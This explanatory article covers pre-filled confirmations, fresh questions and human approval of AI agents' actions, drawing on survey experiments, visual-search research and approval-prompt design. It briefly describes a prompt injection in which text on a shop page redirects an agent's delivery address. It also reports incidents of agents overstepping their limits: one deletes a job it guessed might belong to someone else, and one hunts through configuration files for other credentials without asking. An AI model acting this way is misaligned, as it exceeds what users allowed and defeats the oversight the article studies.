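# Pre-filled confirmations and fresh questions in human approval of automated actions

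## What counts as a pre-filled confirmation

A pre-filled confirmation is a request that shows a person a stored, inferred or suggested value and asks them to accept or change it. Online shops use these requests at checkout, and voice assistants use them to read back their interpretation of what the user said. A fresh question instead shows no such value and asks the person to supply one. Software that acts on someone's behalf also uses approval prompts, which ask the person to allow or refuse an action the software has already chosen. All three require a human decision before the system acts, but they differ in how much of that decision the person has to make. A quick "yes" doesn't show whether the person checked the details or just wanted to dismiss the prompt.

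For example, a user asks a shopping assistant to reorder a sack of dog food. The assistant needs an address to place the order, but her profile still lists 12 Mill Lane, which she moved out of last month.

The assistant can ask a fresh question: "Which address should this go to?" The user then types her new address. She might get the postcode wrong or give her old street out of habit, but the assistant has no address until she supplies one.

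With a yes/no confirmation, the assistant asks, "Send to 12 Mill Lane?" If the user answers "yes", the food goes to her old house. Answering "no" prevents that, but the assistant then has to ask for the right address, so correcting the address takes her longer than accepting it.

An editable pre-filled field shows the old address, "12 Mill Lane", in a box above a Submit button. Pressing Submit accepts that address. To correct it, the user clears the box and types the new one.

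The assistant could also gather everything into one approval prompt: "Dog food, £38, to 12 Mill Lane, Thursday, card ending 4417. Approve this order?" Her answer now covers five details, including the address. A refusal alone does not show whether the address was wrong, the price was too high or the whole order was a mistake.

These forms differ in whether the prompt shows a value, what the easiest response does, and whether the person must produce information or only recognise it as right or wrong.

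| Form | Does it show a value? | What the easiest response does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh question | No | Nothing goes out until she types an address | Produce the address |
| Yes/no confirmation | Yes, on its own | "Yes" accepts 12 Mill Lane | Recognise that the address is out of date |
| Editable pre-filled field | Yes, in a box she can change | "Submit" accepts 12 Mill Lane | Recognise the error, then overwrite it |
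| Approval prompt for the order | Yes, among other details | "Approve" accepts the address and places the order | Spot one wrong detail and judge the order as a whole |

The yes/no question and the editable field are both pre-filled confirmations. The order prompt is an approval prompt with a pre-filled value, so it can fail in the same ways as a yes/no question or an editable field.

Amazon's *Define the Dialog to Collect and Confirm Required Information*, a guide for developers who build applications for the Alexa voice assistant, sorts prompts similarly. "What city are you leaving from?" collects a value, and "You said you're leaving from Seattle, right?" confirms one. A final prompt can then confirm the entire trip, typically by repeating everything the user has provided. The guide advises developers to use confirmations sparingly because frequent ones annoy people. That annoyance is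 part of a prompt's friction, the time and effort it takes before work can continue. Alexa can also check a value against rules and reject, for example, a travel date in the past. Such a rule wouldn't reject 12 Mill Lane, because it is a valid address and the user is the one who knows she has moved out.

Small choices of wording can decide what a person has agreed to. Amazon's *Using Yes/No Intents with Dialog Management* (2018) gives the example of a smartphone sale. The application confirms the storage size and later describes the complete phone before it goes into the cart. But that final confirmation ends by asking whether the customer wants help finding anything else, which the customer can answer without saying anything about the phone.

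A default is the option that takes effect if the person does nothing or takes the easiest step. In an approval prompt, these can have opposite results. For example, an order may not be placed if nobody answers, while the easiest click places it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends denying an action by default when human supervisors are unreachable. This covers the case where nobody answers but doesn't change what the easiest click does.

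### Where the shown value comes from

How often a shown value is wrong depends heavily on where the system got it. Often the value is the user's own earlier answer. Alexa's confirmations repeat something the user said moments ago, and the likely error is a misheard word. The gap is much longer in dependent interviewing, where a survey uses a respondent's earlier answer when asking about the present. The interviewer might read out last year's employer and ask whether the respondent still works there. The respondent may well have answered correctly last year and changed jobs since.

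A saved profile goes out of date in the same way, and usually nothing on the screen shows how old it is. The address 12 Mill Lane was correct when the user entered it, but it may not be now. IMDA gives a business example from Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company whose AI system fills in security questionnaires. Early in development, the system tended to give inaccurate answers when it drew on expired versions of documents, or on a previous questionnaire based on documents that had since gone out of date. The team responded by adding version and expiry dates to the source material. A home address has no expiry date, but an assistant could at least show when the user last confirmed it.

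A value the model inferred is different, because the user never supplied it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's AI coding agent, includes an example adapted from its internal incident log. A user said "cancel my job". The agent queried the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although that job might have belonged to someone else. A shopping assistant that guessed the Mill Lane address from the user's last ten orders would be taking the same kind of risk.

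When a pre-filled value is text from an outside source, an error in it may be deliberate. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI applications to external servers, lets a server send a form with default values, which applications that support defaults should fill in. It requires the application to make clear which server is requesting the information and to let the user review and change the answers before sending them. Those safeguards matter because an outsider can choose a value to mislead the user. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a file or web page that the agent will read. Text on a shop page could instruct the agent to substitute another address, and the attacker would have reason to choose one that differs from the real address by a single digit.

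The source of a pre-filled value matters a lot because it affects how often the value is wrong. If a share *p* of the shown values is wrong and people correct a share *c* of those (the correction rate), the share still wrong afterward is *p*(1 − *c*), ignoring the occasional person who spoils a correct value. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of saved addresses are out of date and 40% of the affected users notice and correct them. Then 1.2% of parcels go to the wrong address. A fresh question that people answered wrongly 3% of the time would do worse, even though most people who saw a wrong saved address left it unchanged. If the address is instead a careless inference that is wrong 20% of the time, the same correction rate sends 12% of parcels to the wrong address.

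### A wrong value and a wrong action

Sending the dog food to 12 Mill Lane is a mistake about a value, because the user wanted the order and one detail of it was wrong. Suppose instead that she had only asked what the dog food costs, and the assistant drew up an order with the right price, card and new address. That order should not happen even though every detail is correct, because she didn't ask to buy anything.

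Researchers need a separate measure for each failure. The correction rate is the share of wrong pre-filled values that people change, and the catch rate is the share of harmful or unauthorised actions that a reviewer refuses. The remedies differ too. LangChain's *Human-in-the-Loop*, the documentation for a toolkit for building AI agents, describes one response for editing the details of an action before it runs and another for rejecting the action. If a prompt doesn't allow edits, a reviewer who spots a wrong address has to refuse an order she wants.

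In another case Anthropic describes, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials without asking. A reviewer could only have refused, because there was no field to correct. The "cancel my job" case falls between the two failures, since the user did want a cancellation and only the wrong target made it dangerous.

Evidence about one failure therefore applies only partly to the other. Both tasks require a person to look at what is on the screen, and in both the easy answer is usually "yes", so a study of people who confirm an outdated address is some evidence about how people treat approval prompts. But a user checking her own address only needs to compare it with what she already knows. Someone reviewing a database command may read every character and still not know whether the database is a test copy or the live one. Low correction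 rates in a survey are thus weak evidence about how well engineers judge commands. Likewise, if an engineer approves a harmful command because he misunderstands it, that doesn't show he would overlook his own old address.

### How an AI agent's approval prompt works

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans and takes actions over several steps towards a user's goal. The model acts by writing a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command, edit a file or place an order, and the program around the model carries out the request. Approval happens after the model writes the request and before the program carries it out.

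In LangChain's description, the model proposes a tool call, and the surrounding program checks it against a policy that lists which actions need review. If the call needs review, the program saves the state of the work and halts until a person decides. The program then runs the call as proposed, runs an edited version, or sends the refusal back to the model, which continues from there.

The choices are fairly standard. Agent Client Protocol's *Tool Calls*, part of a specification for messages between agents and the applications through which people use them, lists four: allow once, allow always, reject once and reject always. The tool call has the status "pending" while it awaits an answer. Counts of approvals can be misleading because the protocol does not require agents to ask for permission, and the application may answer automatically according to the user's settings. An approval in a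 log may therefore not have come from a person who read the request.

Anthropic documents a complete example from Claude Code. The prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite") and the command ("npm test"). The user can approve the command, approve it and stop further questions about commands of this type, approve it and hand later approvals to an automatic classifier, or refuse it. If the user refuses and adds a comment, the agent receives the comment as the reason and keeps working. In the main conversation, a refusal without a comment stops the agent's turn.

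"Don't ask again" answers the current prompt and also creates a standing rule, which decides in advance whether a whole class of actions is allowed, refused or referred to the user. In the "npm test" example, the saved rule ends in an asterisk that stands for any text, so it covers a family of commands, and it applies to future sessions in the same code repository. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. The program enforces these rules whatever the model attempts. Anthropic says Claude Code offers the lasting options only when the prompt can show everything they would permit.

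Standing rules spare users many prompts, but they can also repeat an early mistake. If the dog owner had chosen "yes, and don't ask again for orders from this shop", every later sack would go to Mill Lane without a prompt showing her the address. Some products guard against a related problem. According to IMDA, CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, can require fresh approval when a new command resembles one the user has already allowed but adds something suspicious, such as an unexpected write to a file.

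### Human-in-the-loop approval and the evidence about it

Human-in-the-loop approval means that an automated process waits for a person's decision before an action takes effect. The person may review every action or only critical ones, such as large payments. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), reserves the word "meaningful" for involvement that improves the decisions. The opposite is rubber-stamping, which means approving something without examining it. The difference can matter legally. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), cites EU guidelines under which routinely applying a machine's output without actually influencing the result does not count as human involvement.

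Several terms describe how reviewers become less careful. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), links it to people over-trusting a system that has been reliable in the past. Habituation is a weakening response to a stimulus that repeats without consequence. Approval fatigue is the broader term for a decline in care over many approval requests, whether the cause is habituation, tiredness or learned trust.

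Experiments can measure these effects most directly because the researchers know which values or actions are wrong. The EDPS report describes one from the journal *Radiology* (2023), in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI-suggested scores. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were incorrect. Survey experiments can similarly compare stored answers with fresh questions by giving each version to different respondents. Experiments are somewhat artificial, however, and participants may take more or less care than they would at work.

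Product logs and administrative records capture ordinary behaviour on a far larger scale, but they seldom show which approvals were mistakes. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, which could mean that reviewers are careless or that the agent mostly proposes sensible actions. IMDA suggests that organisations watch for low override rates and short response times as possible signs of rubber-stamping. Without an independent check on the actions themselves, such measures can do little more than suggest a problem.

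Interviews and failure reports can show why a particular check failed, but not how often checks fail. In Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016 to 2019), software compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax data and issued debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices. According to the EDPS account, investigations found that many employees processed them without proper review, under internal policies and performance targets that prioritized volume over accuracy. A better-worded prompt would probably not have helped these employees much.

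## Why people accept what is already filled in, and when that does harm

Researchers have at least eight explanations for why someone submits a form that is pre-filled with her old address. The explanations overlap, and several can be true of the same person, but they call for different remedies. For example, a bolder typeface won't help someone who has forgotten the right answer, and a bonus for accuracy won't help much. A useful way to test each explanation is therefore to ask which change to the prompt would make people correct more errors if that explanation were true.

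### Memory, effort and agreement

Recognising a value is easier than recalling one, but a person may accept a value simply because it feels familiar. *Dependent Interviewing and Sub-Optimal Responding* (Eggs and Jäckle, 2015) traces this worry about surveys to a 2004 paper by Hoogendoorn. If this is why people confirm wrong values, they should do so most often for facts they remember poorly. Almost everyone would reject an old home address, but many would accept the wrong end date for a welfare payment. Paying them to be careful would do little, because they don't remember the correct date.

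Satisficing means stopping at the first acceptable answer instead of searching for the best one. Herbert Simon introduced the term in 1956. Krosnick and Alwin applied it to surveys in *Satisficing* (1987), proposing that respondents settle for a satisfactory answer when a better one would take a lot of thought or motivation. A pre-filled value is the first acceptable answer on the screen, so a satisficer stops there even though she could have remembered the right one. If satisficing is the cause, a reward or a shorter form should help, and the same people should also take shortcuts elsewhere, such as giving every item in a list the same rating.

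Acquiescence is a general tendency to say yes. Lee Cronbach described it in 1942 in true-false tests, where unsure students guessed "true" more often than "false". In an interview, people may also agree because they want to be liked or to avoid an argument. Reversing the question separates acquiescence from satisficing. When asked "Has your address changed?", someone who is acquiescing will say "yes" even if they haven't moved, while a satisficer will say "no" to avoid typing a new address. Acquiescence should also matter less in an editable field, because the field doesn't require a yes-or-no answer.

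A data error in a German panel survey allowed Eggs and Jäckle to test some of these ideas. Interviewers told some households that they had been receiving a welfare benefit at the last interview, although the households had reported then that it had ended. Government records showed the true history. Respondents with more complicated benefit histories were more likely to leave the false statement uncorrected. The usual predictors of satisficing did not predict this, nor did shortcuts elsewhere in the interview or interviewer characteristics, but personality seemed to be related.

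That pattern fits poor memory better than low effort, but it doesn't rule out satisficing. Krosnick and Alwin's account also predicts more shortcuts when a question is hard, so both explanations predict problems when a respondent's history is complicated. Education and age, two of the predictors, are rough stand-ins for mental ability, and a modest effect could easily go undetected in a sample of a few hundred households. The wording was also unusual, because interviewers asked until when the benefit had continued, not whether the stored information was correct. Respondents could correct that information only by disputing the question's premise.

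### Defaults and anchors

A stored address in an editable field is also a default, because accepting it is the easiest step. *Partitioning Default Effects* (Dinner, Johnson, Goldstein and Liu, 2011) distinguishes three reasons why people stay with defaults. The first is effort, since overwriting an address takes longer than pressing Submit. The second is implied recommendation. A customer may assume that the shop ticked standard delivery because most people are happy with it. The third is the reference point. People tend to judge alternatives as gains or losses relative to the default, and losses weigh more heavily, so giving up pre-selected insurance can feel like a loss even to a customer who never asked for it.

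An experimenter can remove these influences one at a time. If accepting the default and changing it each take one click, effort no longer favours accepting. If people know that a coin toss chose the default, they have no reason to read it as advice. Any preference for the default that remains after both changes is evidence that it acts as a reference point.

When an old home address is already filled in, people probably accept it mainly because changing it takes effort. They don't see the address as a recommendation, and they lose nothing they want by correcting it. Implied recommendations and reluctance to give something up can have more influence on a donation or a privacy setting, where there isn't a correct answer. Much of the large literature on defaults concerns preferences like these, which is a reason for caution in applying it to factual confirmations.

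Anchoring works differently, because a number can pull people's estimates towards it even when nobody would accept it as the answer. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in 1974 with a wheel rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. After it stopped, they asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

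Unlike other explanations, anchoring predicts that people will change a wrong value, but not by enough. Suppose a form shows last year's income of £30,000 and the true figure is now £40,000. An anchored respondent might enter £34,000. This counts as a success in a simple correction rate, although the answer is still £6,000 too low. Anchoring applies much less to addresses, since people don't adjust a street name part of the way.

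### Repetition, trust and reasonable inattention

Unlike the explanations so far, habituation depends on repetition. Its standard signs, according to Richard Thompson and William Spencer's 1966 review, include that the response recovers after a break and returns when a different, strong stimulus intervenes. If people habituate to prompts, a person should read the first one and ignore the fiftieth, and a new design or a week's holiday should bring back some of her attention. Someone who simply can't remember the answer should do equally badly on the first and fiftieth prompts.

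A habit is a learned action that a familiar cue sets off, though it can look like habituation. *Quantifying the Impact of Making and Breaking Interface Habits*, by Garaialde, Bowers and colleagues, measured habits by having 19 people use a laptop to pick the side of the screen that showed the correct name for a picture. The names appeared in random positions for 80 trials, stayed in fixed positions for 80, and then became random again. Average response time fell from 1,158 to 722 milliseconds when the positions were fixed, then rose to 1,184 when they became random again. Accuracy rose from 93.8% to 97.6%, then dropped to 92.4%.

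The researchers ran a similar experiment on people's own phones, with about five dialogs a day and at least 22 days per phase. The 12 participants who supplied enough data again became faster with a stable layout, but no more accurate. Both samples were small, and neither experiment included a dialog in which the practised response would do harm. Averages over a whole phase may also hide a burst of mistakes just after the layout changed. The laptop result still shows why quick answers are ambiguous, because the fast response was also the right one while the layout was stable. When "yes" is the right answer to an approval prompt a hundred times in a row, people learn the same kind of quick press, and it leads to a mistake only when the right answer is "no".

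Automation bias, an idea Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced in 1996, is about trust in the source. It predicts that people will accept the same address more often when it is labelled "found by our system" than when it is labelled "entered by another customer", even on the first prompt and even when correcting it takes one click. People should also trust the machine less after seeing it make an obvious mistake, whereas the effort of overwriting a field stays the same.

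Finally, inattention may be reasonable. Christopher Sims's work on rational inattention (2003) treats attention as a limited resource that people use where it benefits them most. Suppose a check takes five seconds, one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a harmful request costs £10. Checking then saves at most a penny per request, while five seconds of a person's time are worth 1.7 pence at £12 an hour, so approving everything is sensible.

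If this account is right, people will take more care when stakes rise or bad requests become more common. A purely habituated user would approve a £10,000 transfer without checking it if the box looked the same as always, while a user whose inattention was reasonable would slow down. But she can only do that if she can tell which prompts are important before deciding whether to read them, and designers remove that signal when they give trivial and dangerous requests an identical box.

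### Why people miss rare targets

Reasonable inattention and habituation are both reasons to expect people to overlook harmful requests when harmless ones vastly outnumber them. The best-controlled evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a target among other items. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, varied how often a target appeared. According to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, observers missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when 1% did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

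Experts show it too. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which radiologists read 100 mammograms in a test session, half of them with cancer. The researchers also added the same 100 cases to the hospital's normal workload over many months, where cancer was rare. In the normal workload, the radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers, more than double their miss rate on the same images in the test session. The cancers were fairly subtle, so the 30% doesn't describe the hospital's ordinary performance.

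People are even more likely to miss targets that are rarer still. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

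Signal detection theory separates two possible causes. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell targets from harmless items, and the criterion is how much evidence they need before reporting a target. Suppose harmless items produce evidence averaging 0 and targets produce evidence averaging 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Someone who reports a target whenever the evidence exceeds 1 misses 16% of targets and raises false alarms on 16% of harmless items. If they raise their criterion to 1.5, they miss 31% of targets and raise false alarms on 7% of harmless items, even though their sensitivity hasn't changed.

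*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found mostly a shift in observers' criterion. When targets were rare, observers demanded more evidence before reporting one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the most extreme results and the researchers could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

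Some shift of this kind makes statistical sense. In the example above, if 1% of items are targets and all errors are equally bad, a criterion of about 3.3 minimises errors. It misses 90% of targets but gets fewer than 1% of all decisions wrong, compared with 16% for the neutral criterion of 1. But errors are rarely equally bad. If missing a target is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion goes back to 1. People who adjust for how rare targets are, but not for how bad it is to miss one, will therefore miss too many.

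People do respond to the stakes, but only partly. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards helped people detect rare targets, but prevalence had the stronger influence when the two conflicted. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* argues that people have little voluntary control over the effect of prevalence and can't remove it by reminding themselves that the target is important. This counts against reasonable inattention as a full explanation, since a person who was simply choosing how much attention to give could choose to give more.

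Haste is another reason people accept what is already filled in. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff found that people responded faster when targets were rare, and that they caught many of their misses when they could correct their last response. An undo button might therefore let people correct some hasty approvals, if the action can be briefly delayed or reversed.

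Attention can also drift. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a coloured T among Ls, with targets on either 10% or 50% of trials. After a quarter of the trials, they asked participants whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of their statistical comparisons, mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect. The title somewhat overstates the evidence. The competing models often fitted almost equally well, and the researchers conclude that rarity probably also has some direct effect. They also couldn't randomly assign people to daydream, so whatever made someone's mind wander may have impaired their search in other ways.

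Caruso and colleagues found a larger criterion shift in experiments where people learned after every trial whether they were right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Many real prompts give no such feedback, so laboratory results may overstate the shift for them. But an approval that nobody complains about may also feel like confirmation, even if an error surfaces months later.

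Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, review plausible remedies that failed, such as making people wait before answering, filming them, and showing them which parts of the display they hadn't looked at. They instead planted known targets. In one experiment, 102 students searched 250 ordinary displays, 10% of which contained a target. Some blocks also included 50 extra trials with feedback. In those blocks, the students found more of the real targets and still raised few false alarms. They also searched longer before giving up, for an average of 2.99 seconds compared with 2.76.

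In a later experiment in the same paper, the benefit was greater the more often the planted targets matched the real ones. So planting wrong addresses in confirmation prompts might teach people to check addresses without helping them catch wrong quantities.

Searching for a hidden T also differs from checking one address in a box, because the searcher has to find the target before judging it. Changes in criterion, haste and drifting attention seem likely to affect both tasks, but the size of the effect may differ. The safest conclusion is that a correction rate measured when errors are common may overstate how often people correct them in a system where they are rare.

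Cleaning up stored data still reduces the number of errors that get through, although each remaining error is more likely to be missed. At Wolfe and colleagues' miss rates, people checking 1,000 displays would miss 35 targets if there were 500, and 3 if there were 10. If they stayed as vigilant when targets were rare, they would miss an average of 0.7 of the 10.

### When a stored answer beats a fresh question

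The earlier formula *p*(1 − *c*), with *p* the share of stored values that are wrong and *c* the correction rate, ignores people who spoil a right value. If they wrongly change a share *f* of the right values, the error rate of a pre-filled confirmation becomes

*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

The stored answer is better whenever this total is below *e*, the error rate of a fresh answer. Setting the two equal gives the break-even value of *p*:

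*p*\* = (*e* − *f*) / (1 − *c* − *f*)

The formula assumes that every correction is right. If *f* = 0, *e* = 2% and *c* = 1/3 (roughly the rate in an American survey that Eggs and Jäckle cite), the break-even is 0.02 divided by 2/3, or 3%. If fewer than 3% of stored values are wrong, showing them produces fewer errors than asking afresh.

The table gives the pre-filled error rate for several values of *p* and *c*, to compare with the 2% for a fresh question.

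| Share of stored values that are wrong | People correct one third | People correct two thirds | People correct 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.67% | 0.33% | 0.1% |
| 3% | 2% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 6.7% | 3.3% | 1% |
| 20% | 13.3% | 6.7% | 2% |

Stored values also go out of date. Suppose every address is right on the first day and 1% of the remaining correct ones become wrong each month. The share of wrong addresses after *t* months is 1 − 0.99^*t*, which is 2.97% after three months and 3.94% after four. With a one-third correction rate, this share passes the break-even early in the fourth month. If people corrected 90% of wrong addresses, the break-even would be 20%, and the share wouldn't reach it until the 23rd month. A designer could therefore show recent values and ask afresh about old ones, if the system records when the user last confirmed each value.

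The break-even depends on the assumptions. If 2% of corrections contain an error of their own, it falls only from 3% to 2.97%. If half of them are wrong, as might happen when people adjust an income figure by too little, it falls to 2.4%. Accidental changes also lower it, to about 2.3% when *f* is 0.5%. The prevalence experiments suggest that the correction rate may also depend on *p*, so a value of *c* measured in a test full of planted errors may not apply to a clean database.

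At *p* = 1%, the stored address produces a third as many errors as the fresh question (0.67% against 2%), but all of them are among people who have moved. A stored address leaves 67% of those people with the wrong answer, while a fresh question leaves only 2% if they type as accurately as everyone else. A shop may reasonably accept that in exchange for fewer errors overall, but a researcher who wants to count how many people moved should not, because most of the moves would be missing from the data.

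### The cost of an error and the cost of asking

A fresh question also takes longer, so it has to prevent enough harm to justify the delay. Let *L* be the cost of an error and *k* the extra cost of asking afresh instead of showing the stored value. A fresh question is worth its friction when

(pre-filled error rate − *e*) × *L* > *k*

Suppose typing an address takes 15 seconds longer than confirming one, which costs 5 pence at £12 an hour. With the one-third correction rate and 10% of stored addresses wrong, the fresh question prevents about 4.7 errors per 100 orders. It pays for itself if an error costs more than about £1.07, so it is worthwhile for a £38 sack of dog food. At *p* = 4%, it prevents only two errors in 300 orders, so an error would have to cost at least £7.50 to justify the extra time.

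At *p* = 1%, the fresh question causes more errors than it prevents, so no value of *L* is high enough to justify it. Higher stakes then strengthen the case for showing the stored value, contrary to the intuition that important decisions always deserve a fresh question. For these decisions, it makes more sense to raise the correction rate or get a second source for the value.

The system could also act without asking. Its error rate is then *p*, and a confirmation would reduce it by *pc*, provided nobody changes a correct value to a wrong one. At *p* = 1% and *c* = 1/3, a confirmation on the £38 order saves about 13 pence and takes perhaps five seconds of the user's time, worth 1.7 pence. On a £2 order it saves less than a penny, so the prompt isn't worth showing. These sums probably understate the drawbacks of asking, since each unnecessary prompt may also make the user less careful with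 the next one.

Some errors also do more harm than others. A typing mistake often produces a postcode that doesn't exist, which software can reject, but an old address is valid, so the parcel goes to the wrong home. If an undetected old address does twice as much harm as a typical typing error, the break-even in the example halves to 1.5%.

### When an attacker or a faulty system chose the value

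All these calculations assume that wrong values are accidental, that *p* is a stable frequency, and that a correction rate measured on past errors will apply to the next one. The last two assumptions can fail when someone plants a wrong value on purpose.

An attacker who changes a single digit of an address may push the correction rate close to zero. He can also target the most expensive orders and repeat whatever works, so *p* rises as *c* falls. Suppose one request in 1,000 carries a thief's address, users catch 5% of those, and each one they miss costs £500. The expected loss is about 48 pence per request. Outdated addresses that are ten times as common, with a one-third correction rate and a £38 loss each, cost about 25 pence per request. Counting wrong values would therefore make theft look like the smaller problem, even though it causes nearly twice the loss.

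Attackers can exploit users' habits. Garaialde and colleagues warn of dialogs that look familiar but do something different, and of phishing pages that copy a trusted website. Because the user responds out of habit, the attacker only has to reproduce the cue.

A fresh question helps here because the user's answer doesn't come from the attacker's text. If she types her address without seeing the agent's version, the program can compare the two and stop the order when they differ. The comparison doesn't help if she copies the address from the same compromised page, or if the order itself is unauthorised.

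Errors can cluster even when nobody intends to deceive the user. A software update that swaps billing and delivery addresses might raise the error rate *p* from 1% to 30% overnight, while users keep confirming because months of correct addresses have made them confident. Last month's error rate is then a poor guide to which question to ask today.

When a value is inferred, the user may also not know the right answer. Someone who told an agent to cancel "my job" on a computing cluster might neither recognise the job's identifier nor be able to supply it. Both 1 − *c* and *e* are then high, so neither a confirmation nor a fresh question protects much against error. The system would do better to show facts the user can judge, such as who started the job and when.

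## Panel surveys: stored answers tested against fresh questions

A panel survey interviews the same people at regular intervals, often once a year, and repeats many of its questions to measure what has changed in their lives. Survey researchers have long disagreed about whether interviewers should remind people of their previous answers, so they have run experiments that randomly assign people either to hear their old answer or to get a fresh question. Government records sometimes show which answers were right. These experiments are the closest anyone has come to a direct test of stored answers against fresh questions, and they mostly concern facts that people should know about themselves, such as whether they work full-time.

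Dependent interviewing, the use of earlier answers in a later interview, has two main forms. In the proactive form, which is a pre-filled confirmation, the interviewer reads out the old answer before asking about the present: "Last time we interviewed you, you said you were an employee. Is that still the case?" In the reactive form, the interviewer asks a fresh question and mentions the old answer only if the new one doesn't fit with it. *The Effects of Dependent Interviewing on Responses to Questions on Income Sources* (Lynn, Jäckle and colleagues, 2006) gives an example of the reactive form from a Canadian survey. If someone reports a wage that is lower than last year's, or more than 10% higher, the interviewer sees both amounts on screen and asks about the difference.

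### What fresh questions get wrong

When interviewers ask a fresh question every year, people report more change than really happens. A woman who has kept the same job may call herself a "shop assistant" one year and a "retail worker" the next, and the survey office may put the two descriptions in different categories. She may also forget to mention a small benefit she still receives.

Researchers can see many of these errors in the timing of reported changes, because people's real incomes don't follow the interview schedule. A large American income survey interviews people every four months and asks about each month separately. As Lynn and colleagues explain, someone who forgets a benefit tends to leave it out for all four months, so reported changes cluster at the boundary between one interview's months and the next. In surveys with yearly interviews, the peaks come every 12 months.

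Reminding people of their previous answers reduces the amount of change they report. Al Baghal (2016), in *The Impact of Dependent Interviewing Wording and Survey Factors*, analysed the Innovation Panel, a British survey that researchers use for experiments. When interviewers had asked fresh questions in two successive years, 22.6% of answers changed. People later reported a change only 11.3% of the time when they heard their previous answer first. The two figures come from different years, however, and the lower one isn't necessarily more accurate, since people may have failed to mention real changes.

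Lynn and colleagues compared the methods in a randomised experiment on sources of income. People left out more sources when asked only a fresh question than with either kind of dependent interviewing, especially sources that were common or easy to forget. In 2012 Lynn and colleagues published a similar comparison that checked answers against government benefit records. According to Eggs and Jäckle, proactive reminders substantially reduced the number of benefits people failed to report, without leading more people to report benefits they weren't receiving.

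*Dependent interviewing*, a study of the Dutch Labour Force Survey, linked an employment register to answers given before and after the survey stopped using reminders. It estimated that reminders had reduced random errors, which differ unpredictably from one interview to the next, but had no significant effect on systematic ones. A reminder can stop someone from describing the same job in two ways, but it is less likely to help if she misunderstands the question in the same way every time.

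### Two accidents with wrong answers

These experiments used reminders that were mostly accurate. The best evidence of how people react to a wrong one comes from two data-processing mistakes.

The National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1997 (NLSY97), an American panel, once loaded the wrong stored answers by mistake. For a question about welfare income, it used people's answers from two interviews earlier instead of from the latest one. For 610 respondents the two answers differed, so the survey reminded them of the opposite of what they had last said. Alison Aughinbaugh and Rosella Gardecki analysed the mistake in an unpublished 2008 manuscript, which Eggs and Jäckle summarise. Only about a third of the 610 corrected the reminder. People who scored higher on an intelligence measure, or whom interviewers had rated as more honest, corrected it more often. But Aughinbaugh and Gardecki didn't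 know who had been receiving welfare. If someone had misreported at the latest interview, the older answer was true and they were right to accept it.

Eggs and Jäckle studied the other mistake, which occurred in a German panel called PASS. Interviewers wrongly told respondents in 393 households that their welfare benefit had still been continuing at the last interview. In 69.9% of these households, the respondents did not correct the statement. Most of these respondents gave an end date after the last interview, while others said they were still receiving the benefit.

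Eggs and Jäckle could link 354 of the households to benefit records. In 74 of these, the household had been receiving the benefit at the last interview but had failed to report it, so the mistaken statement happened to be true. All but six of the 74 accepted it. For the other 280 the statement was false, and 100 (35.7%) corrected it while 180 (64.3%) did not. If the American reminders were accidentally right equally often, and people accepted those at the same rate, the correction rate for false reminders there would have been about 40% instead of a third.

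Among households whose payments had stopped one to three months before the last interview, 80.4% accepted the false statement, compared with 48.2% of those whose payments had stopped at least 14 months before. The share was also higher among people with two or more periods on the benefit around that time (84.4%) than among those with one or none (60.4%). This is what one would expect if people were misdating events. Someone whose payments stopped in September, two months before a November interview, could easily remember them as lasting until December.

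Still, nearly half of the people with the longest gap accepted the statement, and it's hard to believe they were all wrong about the date by more than a year. The wording probably contributed, since the interviewers never directly asked people to confirm the statement. The statement was also plausible, because all of these people had received the benefit recently. Eggs and Jäckle expect far fewer people in the general population to accept a false claim that they had been on welfare.

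Most people who accepted a false statement about the past still answered correctly about the present. Among the 280 households, 12.0% of those who let the statement stand then misreported whether they were currently receiving the benefit, compared with 1.0% of those who objected. Some of this gap may exist because people with complicated histories make more mistakes of both kinds. Accepting the false statement mostly damaged the record of when their payments had stopped.

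### Which wording works best

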